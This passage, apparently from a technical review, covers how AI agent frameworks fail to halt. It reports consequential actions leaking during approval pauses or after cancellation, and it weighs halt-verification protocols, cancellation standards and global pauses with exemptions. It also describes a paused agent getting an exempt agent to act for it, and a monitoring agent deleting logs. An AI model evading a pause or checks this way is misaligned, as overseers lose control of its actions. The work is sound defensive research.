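Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records each completed piece of work so that a program can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat an action on resume, but a sibling action still took effect during an approval pause. Actions also took effect after a timeout, and after a cancellation unless the tool regularly checked in with the engine. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that waiting for approval on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count the sibling action as a departure from documented behavior. Moving an agent to such an engine would still fix only one of the four problems, the repeated action.

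He argues that a framework with parallel branches has to do one of three things. It can make every branch with an outside effect wait for the approval, which loses some of the speed of running in parallel. It can let those branches go ahead without waiting, which is the leak. Or it can check each action just before it takes effect, using a component that doesn't follow the step's own schedule. A framework could build that component itself, so the argument doesn't require a separate product.

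### How often models trigger the leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted the runs in which a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup. He then selected the three tasks most likely to produce this combination and ran four models on them in LangGraph, with a real approval pause.

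| Model | Risky plans across ten tasks | Leaks in 300 live runs on three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 |

The live runs produced 215 leaks in 1,200 attempts, or about 18%. Whenever the model produced the risky plan, the action took effect during the pause. Leaks also occurred in 121 of 300 GPT-4o runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

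The percentages depend on how a model is served. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama almost never produced the risky plan through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But they didn't combine two harmless lookups there either, so their low rates don't show that the models were cautious. The table uses Khan's later measurements through other services, in two cases with newer versions of the model. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which have the highest rates, both date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

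The result of the live test also depends on where the developer puts the approval request. Khan's workflow had the request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If the invoice agent's payment comes after its own approval request on the same branch, the payment waits, as all 363 such actions did in the random workflows. Only the harmless lookup beside it goes ahead. The 215 leaks are therefore good evidence that a pause doesn't cover sibling actions, but a poor estimate of how often an action with its own approval step runs during a pause. The dangerous case is a plan with two consequential actions where only one has an approval step.

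Ordinary tasks rarely produced the original pattern. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines. In 71 of those turns the model requested a consequential action, and it never added a harmless lookup to the same turn. The models usually requested several lookups at once and then made changes one at a time, so Khan calls the fault latent. GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, while Claude never did.

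Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan wrote five tasks that each required two actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common in the benchmark, whose own solutions need at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. The leak also occurred when hostile text in an agent's input had led the model to the risky plan.

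### Users' reports and later fixes

Khan found 13 public reports of these failures that other people had filed with the developers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six describe actions or steps that repeat on resume, and two describe work that continues after cancellation. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex program also kept running after a timeout, although Khan's own timeout probe found no fault in that framework. The other five concern several approval requests open at once. None of them describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding, so the evidence for the sibling leak comes from Khan's experiments alone. The reports can't show how often these failures happen, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many failures went unnoticed.

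The reports about simultaneous approvals matter to a company that tries to avoid the leak by requiring separate approval for each consequential action. The user jamesheavey, for example, wrote a script to test whether LangGraph collects every request when several tools need approval at once. According to Khan, one of LangGraph's maintainers filed an issue that a step with two open requests runs again after a single answer because LangGraph doesn't record which request was answered. That issue was still open in July 2026, though the project had merged a partial fix for single requests. Three related bugs had been closed in January.

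Khan reported a fault in how LangGraph saves its progress. LangChain's documentation describes a "sync" setting that saves every checkpoint, a copy of the run's state, before the next step starts. But LangGraph could save a finished task's results and the next checkpoint in either order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the task and its outside effects, while another didn't. Several developers reproduced the duplicated effects, and three proposed code changes would enforce a fixed order. The documented guarantee doesn't clearly cover this case, because the crash happens while LangGraph is still saving.

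A refusal to save a worker's results can also go unnoticed. The forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* describes a worker that keeps saving results after another worker has replaced it. If a storage component claims to prevent this, the poster wants LangGraph's test suite to require that it visibly refuse the old worker. Raising an error wasn't enough, because the error disappeared without a record in 28 of the 56 configurations the poster tested.

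Searches found no public reply to the paper from the frameworks' maintainers. Some of the results may be out of date, because Khan tested version 1.2.7 and a package index now lists *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), released on 20 November. Updates can also make cancellation worse. According to a code-change note on Coveralls, apparently from LlamaIndex's workflow package, version 2.14.0 delayed the cancellation of parallel steps until a fix restored the earlier behaviour. A company that relies on these commands should probably repeat its own cancellation test after every update.

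### SoundGate

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that runs outside the framework. A short piece of code around each tool, called a wrapper, asks SoundGate for permission and performs the action only if the reply is "release". The request contains the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and a flag that shows whether a person has to approve it. SoundGate then goes through these checks in order:

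1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released an action with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the examples above, SoundGate would refuse the second payment as a duplicate when the agent resumed. It would hold the email to the supplier only if the developer had marked emails as needing approval. SoundGate holds individual actions and doesn't pause the run, so an unmarked email would still go out while the finance director was deciding.

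Whether a payment still goes through after a cancellation or timeout depends on when the tool requests its release from SoundGate. If the wrapper makes the request at 10:00:00, it already has the release when the finance director cancels, and the payment goes through three seconds after the cancellation. If it waits until the bank connection is open at 10:00:05, SoundGate has been told of the cancellation and refuses. Developers should therefore place the request as close to the commit point as they can. Somebody also has to report the cancellation or timeout to SoundGate, because it can't observe the framework's own commands.

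The choice of key also affects which duplicates SoundGate catches. If the key is the invoice number and the agent pays the same invoice four times in one run, SoundGate releases the first payment and refuses the other three. If each payment belongs to a separate run, it releases all four, because it checks for duplicates only within a run. If the key changes at every attempt, it catches no duplicates. SoundGate can also block a payment that was never made. If the payment tool crashes after receiving its release but before paying, SoundGate refuses the retry, and somebody has to notice that the supplier never received the money.

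Khan tested SoundGate with all six frameworks, and it blocked every failure he had found in them. None of the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate leaked. These results depend on every tool call going through SoundGate, and a tool without a wrapper can bypass it. Khan repeated the tests on the five Python frameworks with a network restriction that allowed connections only to SoundGate, so that any tool he had forgotten to wrap would fail with an error instead of acting unnoticed.

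### What the repair costs

To check whether SoundGate interferes with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop episodes with it and 20 without, approving every change immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes that the agent submitted. Permission took a median of 1.1 milliseconds and at most 3.3, in episodes that typically lasted more than half a minute. The agent's score with SoundGate differed from its score without it in 8 of the 20 episodes, and was better with SoundGate in 3 of those 8. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

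SoundGate can also save its decisions to disk before it replies, so that a restart doesn't erase releases and cancellations. In this durable mode, it handled about 12,000 requests a second from 128 simultaneous clients, because it could save many decisions together. With a single client, it handled only 124 requests a second, and each took about 10 milliseconds. The 1.1-millisecond figure therefore probably comes from the version that keeps its records in memory and loses them in a crash. A 10-millisecond delay hardly matters for a payment that needs a person's approval, so a company has little reason to give up the durable mode.

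The Python wrapper is 22 lines long and the JavaScript wrapper is 42. Khan thinks the main effort in adopting SoundGate is finding every tool that needs a wrapper, but he does not measure how long that takes in a large company's code.

### What Khan proved and what he only tested

The formal proofs concern a simplified model of SoundGate's decision rules. Using the proof tool Verus, Khan proved that when requests arrive one at a time, the model never releases the same action twice, never releases a rejected action or one from a cancelled run, and holds actions that need approval. Another tool, TLC, checked every possible order of events for small numbers of runs and actions, about 75 million states in the largest case, and found no violation. Khan then used TLAPS to prove the underlying conditions for any number of runs and actions.

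None of this proves that the program itself follows the model. Khan tested this by giving the program and the model the same 12 million random operations and comparing the results after each one. The results never differed. He also used a tool called Loom to try every possible ordering of two competing threads in three small tests of the real code.

Khan found and fixed two faults in SoundGate. Random testing showed that it could release a held action twice if the agent resubmitted the action without the approval flag. TLC then found that a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after SoundGate had already released it. The proofs don't cover the network connection, the disk or the optional code that keeps three copies of SoundGate in sync, but he tested each of these. He ran all three copies on a single machine. In one test he killed the lead copy, and another took over within two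 seconds and still refused an action that the first had already released.

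## Establishing that a halt is complete

A payment that an agent has started can still go out after the agent is suspended. Suppose an invoice agent reserves $50,000 at the bank at 09:59 and leaves a message in an outside payment service's queue, asking a worker program there to complete the payment. The finance director then suspends the agent. A minute later, the payment service has acknowledged her request to cancel the agent's task, the agent's access token no longer works, and its program has exited. The worker can still complete the payment when it reaches the message at 10:05, because it needs neither the agent's program nor its token.

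Zhu and Wang use a case like this to show that the usual signs of a stop, even together, don't establish that a halt is complete. The finance director needs quiescence, the state in which the withdrawn authority can cause no further effect. She could shut down the worker, but that would also stop the salaries it pays on behalf of the head of HR, who has done nothing wrong.

| Report | What it establishes | What may still act |
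|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | A service received the request | The task and anything it started elsewhere |
| Program exited | One program on one computer has stopped | Queued messages, timed jobs and copied passwords |
| Token revoked | Its issuer no longer accepts it | Tokens derived from it and requests already accepted |
| A provider has nothing outstanding | That provider's own list is empty | Messages travelling between providers |

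### Cancellation is a request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its Tasks extension, which the Agentic AI Foundation places in the protocol's specification of 28 July 2026, is for long-running tool calls. The server that runs the tool returns an identifier, which the agent's software uses to check on the task or request its cancellation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server to acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't require it to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" after the request, and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect. The agent's software may also delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it sends the request. A company that allows this could lose the identifier it needs to find out, for example, whether a payment went through.

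Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for agents that pass tasks to one another, offers no stronger guarantee. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel command, says that if the agent supports cancellation, developers should expect no more updates about the task. The finance director would therefore hear nothing if the payment had stopped, and might also hear nothing if it had gone through. She can't easily inspect the other agent either, because A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

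In the defence company Anduril's task system, a task that hasn't reached an agent yet is cancelled immediately, according to *CancelTask*. Once an agent has the task, that agent decides whether it can still cancel, and if it can't, it has to report an error with an explanation. This is more useful than a bare acknowledgement, although the company still has to trust the agent's answer.

These designs are reasonable because no protocol can call back a payment that has already left the bank. But an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has stopped.

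### Two empty queues

Asking every provider whether it has work left doesn't settle the matter either, even if they all answer truthfully:

- 10:00:00: The payment service sends a payment message to the bank and removes it from its queue.
- 10:00:01: The payment service checks its queue and reports that it is empty.
- 10:00:02: The bank checks its incoming queue and reports that it is empty.
- 10:00:03: The message arrives, and the bank pays.

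Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1980s as termination detection, which means establishing that a computation spread over many machines has finished. It has finished when every process is idle and no message is still travelling.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1980) showed how to detect that a computation is over when it starts at one process and spreads by messages. Processes acknowledge every message they receive, usually immediately. But if a message wakes an idle process, that process delays acknowledging it until it is idle again and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. Once the starting process is idle and has all its acknowledgements, the whole computation is over.

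Mattern (1987) developed methods that count messages instead. A single count of messages sent and received can mislead because the processes keep working during it. Suppose a counter visits process A, which has sent and received nothing. B then sends A a message, and A responds by sending one message to B and another to C. If the counter visits B after A's message has arrived there, but visits C before the other message arrives, it finds a total of one message sent and one received. These totals match even though the message to C is still in transit. One of Mattern's methods therefore counts twice and accepts the result only if the sent and received totals from both counts are all equal. In this example, the second count would find three messages sent.

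Zhu and Wang borrow the treatment of messages in transit, but authority and computation can end at different times. A test for idle processes would miss a job that is scheduled for Monday morning and still has the right to pay. It would also keep reporting a problem while the shared worker was busy with payroll, even long after the invoice agent's authority had ended.

### The protocol

Their protocol follows authority instead of activity. It uses the term "carrier" for anything that can preserve authority or pass it on, such as a task, a password, a queued message, a timer or a reservation. If the invoice agent's authority belongs to epoch 7, a halt works like this:

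1. A central ledger retires epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8 in one indivisible step. In the same step it fixes a list of every service and message channel that the agent's work could reach, and a list of every message between services already sent under epoch 7. Nobody can issue or extend a permission under epoch 7 after that.
2. Each provider verifies the order and installs a fence, a barrier at the place where an action takes effect. The fence refuses anything that relies on epoch 7.
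3. Each provider accounts for its carriers. Every one of them must have ended, lost its ability to act, committed its effect before the fence, or moved to somebody else's authority.
4. Every message on the list must have exactly one recorded ending. Either a listed recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
5. Each provider signs a certificate with this evidence. A separate verifier combines the certificates only if they concern the same halt, cover the whole list of services and leave nothing unknown.

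Some payments may still slip through before a provider's fence is in place:

- 10:00:00: The ledger retires epoch 7.
- 10:00:01: The bank, which has no fence yet, accepts a payment from epoch 7.
- 10:00:03: The bank installs its fence and then signs a receipt for the payment it accepted at 10:00:01.
- 10:00:05: Another payment from epoch 7 arrives, and the bank refuses it.

The protocol doesn't prevent the payment at 10:00:01, but it does stop anyone from overlooking it. Let $k$ be the moment when provider $p$ accepts an action under the retired epoch, $b_p$ the moment it installs its fence, and $\rho_k$ the moment it records the receipt. The provider's own log must show them in this order:

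$$k \prec_p b_p \prec_p \rho_k$$

All three entries are in the same log, so the bank's clock doesn't have to agree with the ledger's.

The check on messages is also short. Let $T$ be the set of messages that the ledger listed when it retired the epoch, $O$ the set that the providers recorded as sent, and $B$ the set with a recorded ending. The verifier requires

$$O = T = B$$

In the example with two empty queues, the payment message is in $T$ and $O$ but not in $B$, so the verifier can't approve the halt. It compares individual messages rather than totals because the totals would still match if one message got lost and the system counted another twice.

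### Work that somebody else authorised

The shared worker may be holding a task that both the finance director and the head of HR authorised, for example a currency purchase that covers invoices and salaries. The worker needs to record whether either authorisation is enough or whether the task requires both. Zhu and Wang store this as a list of smallest sufficient sets. With $F$ for the finance director's authority and $H$ for the head of HR's, the two possibilities are

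$$\{\{F\}, \{H\}\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{\{F, H\}\}$$

If either is enough to authorize the purchase, the purchase can continue despite the halt. If it needs both, it has to stop when $F$ is withdrawn.

The record also names the set that the task is using. If that set is $\{F\}$, the halt applies to the task even though $\{H\}$ would have been enough. To continue, the task has to switch to $\{H\}$ in one indivisible step. The system checks that the head of HR's authorisation is still current, runs the approval decision again, and confirms that the remaining work is identical and its permitted effects are no wider. It then issues a single-use receipt. Tasks that the purchase has started elsewhere need their own receipts unless the same step covers them.

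These rules probably require more records than most companies keep. If a company doesn't know whose authority a task relied on, it can't move the task safely and has to treat it as unknown.

### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The verifier gives one of three answers. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and every check has passed. "Not quiescent" means there is a specific known problem, such as an open task or a payment that the bank accepted after installing its fence. "Indeterminate" means there is no such known problem, but evidence is missing or contradictory.

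A known problem takes priority over missing evidence. If the bank reports an open payment and the payment service doesn't reply, the result is "not quiescent", and the finance director knows to start with the open payment.

Zhu and Wang prove that waiting can't turn either of the negative answers into "quiescent". Suppose a provider can't list its outstanding work and has no fence. It may have nothing left to do, or it may hold a delayed payment that will go out next week. Everyone outside the provider sees exactly the same thing in both cases, even after an hour of silence, so any method of judging the evidence must give the same answer in both. If that answer is "quiescent", it is wrong when a payment is pending. If the method never answers "quiescent", it can't recognise that the halt is complete when no work remains.

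Unlike a timeout, an expired lease can count as evidence if the bank itself enforces the expiry with a reliable clock and the lease covers everything derived from it.

The cost of this strictness is that some halts will never receive a certificate. The protocol guarantees an eventual "quiescent" only if every provider recovers and answers, and every message reaches an ending. Different services would have to supply different evidence:

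| Service | What may outlast the agent | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| MCP task | The task, the provider's work and further tasks | A final status, coverage of the further tasks, and a fence where effects happen |
| A2A task | The remote task and tasks it passed on | A final status or a fence's refusal, and a record of each task passed on |
| Login service | Tokens and others derived from them | Confirmation of revocation, a limit on how long it takes to spread, and closure of derived tokens |
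| Queue or scheduler | Messages, retries and timed jobs | A fence on new entries, a log without gaps, and an outcome for every accepted message |
| Payment reservation | The reservation and its settlement | A gate on reserving and paying, and a receipt for the outcome |

An MCP or A2A cancellation reply alone supplies almost none of this. Until providers offer more, a company that applied the protocol honestly to a typical agent would probably get "indeterminate" most of the time. That result is still useful because, instead of assuming that the missing service has stopped, the finance director can contain it, for example by having the bank freeze the account.

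### Tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 scenarios. In seven of them, a separate program tried to carry out an effect after it should have stopped. To compare the interventions fairly, they had the program schedule the effect before anybody intervened and acknowledge a cancellation before attempting it.

| Intervention | Runs | Late effect |
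|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Epoch retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Refused in both |
| Epoch retired and fence installed, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Epoch retired and fence installed, but another process had loaded the old state | 1 | Refused |

Retiring the epoch without a fence let the effect through, so the fence was what stopped it. The other ten scenarios included missing evidence, messages in transit and work with a second source of authority. In one, the system refused to let a task that needed two authorisations continue with only one. All 17 scenarios ended as the researchers had specified in advance.

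They also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the main program, and its results matched the main program's on all 17 records. They then altered records in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints, so that the checker couldn't rely on a broken fingerprint to detect the changes. The checker rejected all 44 alterations, including one that moved the sending of a message to after the halt.

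These perfect scores mainly show that the code follows the design. The same researchers wrote the protocol, the scenarios, the expected outcomes and the checker, and the effects were harmless records on one computer. The tests involved no bank, cloud service or outside network. They therefore can't show how long a certificate would take to obtain or whether a real provider could supply the evidence.

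The proof of the wider guarantee rests on nine assumptions. The hardest to meet is probably that the list of services and routes is complete. If the list has a gap, as OpenAI's list of checkpoints did in July 2026, the certificate can satisfy every rule of the protocol while the agent still has access.

### What a halt can't undo

The bank accepted the payment at 10:00:01, before it installed its fence. Even a correct certificate records that payment but doesn't reverse it.

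Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an Internet-Draft on documenting orders to agents, applies the same principle to records. The records must not relabel an earlier action as blocked because a halt came later. But an action can pass through several stages, and a halt may still stop it at a later one. If server A approved a payment at 09:59 and the bank refused it at 10:01, the records should show both the approval and the refusal. If the payment had already entered the bank's system, its outcome stays unknown until the bank confirms it, even if there is proof that the bank refused the next payment.

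To repair a committed effect, somebody has to compensate for it with a new action. Zhu and Wang point to sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for long database transactions. A saga divides a job into steps $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$ and gives each a compensating step $C_i$. If the job has to be abandoned after step $j$, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

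If the invoice agent had bought euros, paid a supplier and emailed a confirmation, the company would send a correction, ask for the money back and then sell the euros. These steps would not exactly restore the situation before the agent acted. The exchange rate may have moved, the supplier may refuse to repay, and the recipient will still have seen the original email.

Compensation also needs new authorization. If the invoice agent is fully suspended, a node should refuse its refund requests like any others, so a person or another agent has to make them. This is also sensible because an agent that pays one invoice five times might request the refund five times.

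The finance director shouldn't wait for a certificate before she calls the bank, since a payment may be easier to recall in the first few minutes. But she can't finish the list of payments to repair until the halt is complete, because a list made at 10:02 would miss the payment that server C accepted at 10:03.

Moloch's emergency actions include a rollback, but nothing in the emergency module carries it out, and its only test checks that it counts as permanent. At most, a rollback order can be an instruction to review everything the agent has done since a certain time and compensate where possible. It can't sensibly mean deleting events, because the ledger exists to preserve them, and deleting the record of a payment wouldn't return the money.

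On that reading, the order is both too broad and too narrow. If the invoice agent has made 40 payments since nine o'clock and four were surplus, the order covers all 40 because it has no field for selecting individual payments. But it names only one agent, so it leaves out the euros that the currency agent bought on the invoice agent's behalf. It also has nowhere to record which refunds succeeded.

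A rollback order also doesn't suspend the agent. Each declaration in Moloch holds a single action, so the finance director needs one declaration to stop the agent and another to order the rollback. If she sends only the rollback, the agent can keep making payments while her staff ask for refunds.

### Evidence that the order arrived

Before anybody can judge whether work has stopped, they need to know which machines received the order. Abak separates seven facts that a log might otherwise reduce to the word "stopped". The table shows what the finance director can establish at 10:01, while server C is cut off:

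| Fact | Server A | Server C |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody decided on the halt | Yes | Yes |
| The issuer created and sent the order | Yes | Yes |
| The order left the issuer's control | Yes | Yes |
| The server was on the list of required recipients | Yes | Yes |
| The server received the order and matched it | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| The server applied or refused it | Applied | Unknown |
| Somebody observed the intended effect | Payment refused | Unknown |

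The report must account for delivery to each required recipient separately. One recipient's receipt can't confirm delivery to another, even when both were sent the same order. If one order goes to three servers and another to five, the report must classify each of the eight deliveries as confirmed, failed, unconfirmed, altered in transit, conflicting, invalid or indeterminate.

The company has to fix the list of recipients before it looks at the replies. Otherwise it could build the list from only the servers that answered, and the halt would appear complete even if other servers never replied. The report must also include orders that have no recipients. If a typing error means that a suspension matches no server, no delivery fails, and a program that checks only for failed deliveries might report complete success.

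Missing evidence doesn't show that an order failed to arrive, either, because C may have received it and been unable to reply. If C's receipt arrives at 10:04, a later report can confirm the delivery, but the company should keep the 10:01 report because it shows what the finance director knew when she made her decisions.

Abak also warns that a complete set of receipts covers only the listed recipients. Zhu and Wang's list of services has the same weakness. Abak, an independent researcher, wrote the draft alone. The implementations it describes are partial and mostly Abak's own, and Abak asks for independent ones. The draft's categories are still simple enough for a company to use in a spreadsheet.

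### Drills on groups of agents

A company can find many of these gaps before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire wants stand-down drills to cover agents working as a team because the July attack showed that tests of single agents can miss what they do together. The article is a short opinion piece and gives no detailed procedure, but the work described above suggests one:

1. Write down every agent, key, server and outside service that the halt should cover, and fix the list.
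2. Give a group of agents work on test accounts. Include a task that one agent has passed to another, a queued payment, a timed job and a reservation at a provider.
3. Wait until each piece of work has started or is definitely scheduled, then disconnect one server.
4. Order the halt and record each server's response separately.
5. Reconnect the server, restart another and let the queues resume.
6. Check the test bank account for late payments, and compare the results with the original list.

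Step 3 matters because an idle agent would pass almost any drill. Zhu and Wang's program had also scheduled its effect before they intervened. The company should keep watching for longer than the longest lease, retry period or timer in the test. It can't wait for a payment scheduled for next year, so it has to search the scheduler for it.

The evidence in step 6 should come from someone who doesn't control the agents or the servers. Abak notes that a different program name or signing key doesn't make an observer independent. If the same administrator can rewrite both the server's log and the supposed confirmation, the two count as one source. A statement from the test bank is better evidence than the log or the confirmation.

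In some drills, the correct result should be an unsuccessful halt. Iman Schrock of EMILIA Protocol contributed such a case to Abak's draft. A freeze has to reach two enforcement points. One payment enters the provider's system before the freeze, and the first enforcement point then blocks a later payment. The second never confirms that it received the order. The correct report lists the freeze as confirmed at the first point only and the earlier payment's outcome as unknown, and it does not mark the halt as complete. If a company's dashboard shows the halt as complete in this drill, the company should fix the dashboard before relying on it in an emergency.

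## Pausing every agent, with exceptions

A suspension stops only the agents that somebody has listed, and the list can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July 2026. A global pause stops every agent, including any the company has forgotten, except those specifically allowed to continue. The finance director might order one if an intruder has taken over several agents and nobody yet knows which.

A pause also stops agents that nobody suspects, which can be expensive. Perez gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, after which the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to all deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the order assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and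 two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

### The rule and Moloch's version of it

Let $G(t)$ be true if a global pause is in force at time $t$, let $X$ be the set of exceptions, and let $S(a,t)$ be true if somebody has fully suspended agent $a$ individually. Then the agent may act only if

$$\big(\neg G(t) \lor a \in X\big) \land \neg S(a,t)$$

Moloch's main check tests the two parts in this order. Suppose a pause begins at 10:00 with the company's monitoring agent as an exception. At 10:20 the head of IT suspends the monitoring agent because it has started deleting logs. When it submits an event at 10:25, the check goes like this:

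1. A pause is in force, so the function looks for the agent's key among the exceptions.
2. The key is there, so the pause doesn't stop the agent.
3. The function then searches the individual suspensions, finds the one from 10:20 and refuses the event.

If the function accepted the event at step 2, nobody could stop an exempt agent without ending the pause or rewriting its exceptions. The separation also means that lifting the pause leaves the monitoring agent suspended. Only this main check enforces the pause, so a node can't skip it.

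Every pause in Moloch has a duration, so a forgotten one can't keep the whole company idle forever, although its expiry doesn't resolve the emergency. The code sets no maximum beyond the longest duration it can store, about 292 million years, and the function that checks whether an order is permanent would return "no" even for a pause that long.

A company should therefore set its own limit, perhaps four hours, and require a new order to extend the pause. Perez similarly recommends that government halt orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. But when a pause expires, every agent it stopped can act again, including the ones the intruder controls. Before then, somebody has to renew the pause or individually suspend the agents still under suspicion.

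### What has to keep running

If a pause stops the monitoring agent, the company can't see whether the other agents have stopped. If it stops the agent that revokes stolen passwords, an intruder can keep using them. Some tasks are also more dangerous to stop partway through than to finish.

Process plants have dealt with this problem for decades. A refinery holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Perez explains that cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release operators are trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order, following written procedures. US workplace safety law requires even an emergency halt to be "safe and orderly", and a court that orders people out of a dangerous workplace must exempt the workers needed to shut it down.

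Standards for machinery separate an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. A global pause in Moloch resembles the immediate cut. Suppose a currency agent has sold $500,000 and is about to buy euros with the proceeds when the pause begins. The company now holds neither its dollars nor its euros, and the exchange rate keeps moving. A controlled stop might look like this:

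- **10:00:** The finance director pauses every agent except the monitoring agent and the currency agent.
- **10:02:** The currency agent buys the euros and records the purchase.
- **10:03:** She issues a new pause that exempts only the monitoring agent.

The list of exceptions shrinks at each stage, and the monitoring agent stays on it until everything else has stopped. A company has to work out the order of the pauses in advance, because nobody will have time to study the currency agent's trades during an emergency.

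A halt should leave the system in a safe state, one in which it can stay without causing harm. The EU AI Act requires a halt in a safe state but, as Perez points out, never defines one. A stationary system isn't necessarily safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec and set too few hand brakes, so the train depended partly on air brakes that a running locomotive kept under pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. Each step looked sensible, but nobody knew that the locomotive was helping to hold the train. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

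Agents can have hidden dependencies of this kind. One agent may renew the reservation that stops a warehouse from releasing dangerous goods, or keep answering a supplier's system that cancels all orders after an hour without a reply. A list of exceptions should therefore start with the processes that would become dangerous if they stopped, then identify the agents those processes need. An exempt agent may also depend on others. For example, the monitoring agent is no use if the pause has stopped the agent that collects its logs.

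California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047 would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. According to Perez, neither that bill nor the AI Kill Switch Act specifies the order in which to apply shutdown measures.

### How exceptions go wrong

The exceptions in Moloch are a list of public keys. The pause has a single reason and no field for why a particular agent is exempt, what it may do, or when its exemption ends. An exempt agent therefore keeps every permission it had before the emergency.

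A paused agent can get an exempt one to do its work, just as a suspended invoice agent could ask the travel-booking agent to make a payment. For example, the invoice agent might tell the incident-response agent that paying a supplier will "restore service". A global pause leaves fewer agents to ask than an ordinary suspension does, but those that remain may have unusually broad permissions, because people tend to exempt the agents they use for repairs.

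An exempt agent may also start helper agents. If each helper has its own key, Moloch refuses the helpers' events, and the exempt agent may be unable to finish the work the company exempted it to do. Developers then have a reason to let helpers sign with the parent's key or inherit its exemption. Either way, one entry on the list can cover any number of agents, and the finance director can't tell how many.

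A stolen key is more valuable during a pause if it belongs to an exempt agent, because the thief can act while the defenders believe that almost everything has stopped. If the company publishes the declaration to its log, anyone who can read the log learns which keys are worth stealing. Attackers have already targeted the equipment that protects a plant during an emergency. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton in a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia. Perez recounts that it was built to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state, and that investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

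Each exception adds another key to protect. If an attacker independently has a 1% chance of controlling each exempt agent, the chance that an attacker controls at least one is about 10% with ten exceptions and 33% with forty. The true figure could be higher or lower, because one intrusion may affect several agents that share a server.

The list is likely to grow because each request for an exception can look reasonable. The sales team doesn't want to lose orders, payroll has a deadline, and nobody wants to be responsible for a missed delivery. Counting exempt agents can also hide how much work continues. If agent $a$ performs $r_a$ consequential actions an hour, the share that continues during the pause is

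$$\frac{\sum_{a \in X} r_a}{\sum_a r_a}$$

Suppose a company has 200 agents and exempts ten busy ones, which each perform 300 actions an hour, from a pause. The other 190 each perform ten an hour. The pause stops 95% of the agents, but 3,000 of the 4,900 actions an hour, or 61%, continue.

### Exempting actions instead of agents

An exception can cover a single task in progress instead of a whole agent. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order took effect immediately but, as Perez notes, let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The exception ended once they landed, and the aircraft couldn't take off again.

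The finance director could write her exceptions in the same way:

| Agent | What it may still do | Reason | When the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Read server and payment logs | To detect agents that are still acting | With the pause |
| Currency | Buy euros for one named trade | The dollars are already sold | After one purchase, or at 10:10 |
| Payroll | Submit the approved salary file | Salaries are due today | After one submission, or at noon |
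| Incident response | Revoke credentials | To lock out the intruder | At noon, unless somebody renews it |

A thief who has the payroll agent's key can do no more through the node than submit a salary file that a person has already approved. The node has to compare the file itself with the approved one, because otherwise the thief could attach the right label to a different file. The time limits are useful even when the exception permits only one action. If the currency agent hasn't bought its euros by 10:10, something has gone wrong and a person should look at the trade.

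Moloch has no exceptions for single actions, but a company can approximate them by combining two orders. It can exempt the payroll agent from the pause but partially suspend it, so that the agent can read but not write or execute. This works only if the node runs all three checks and the suspension lists every capability the agent should lose. Anyone who lifts an unrelated suspension of the same agent would restore all of that agent's capabilities.

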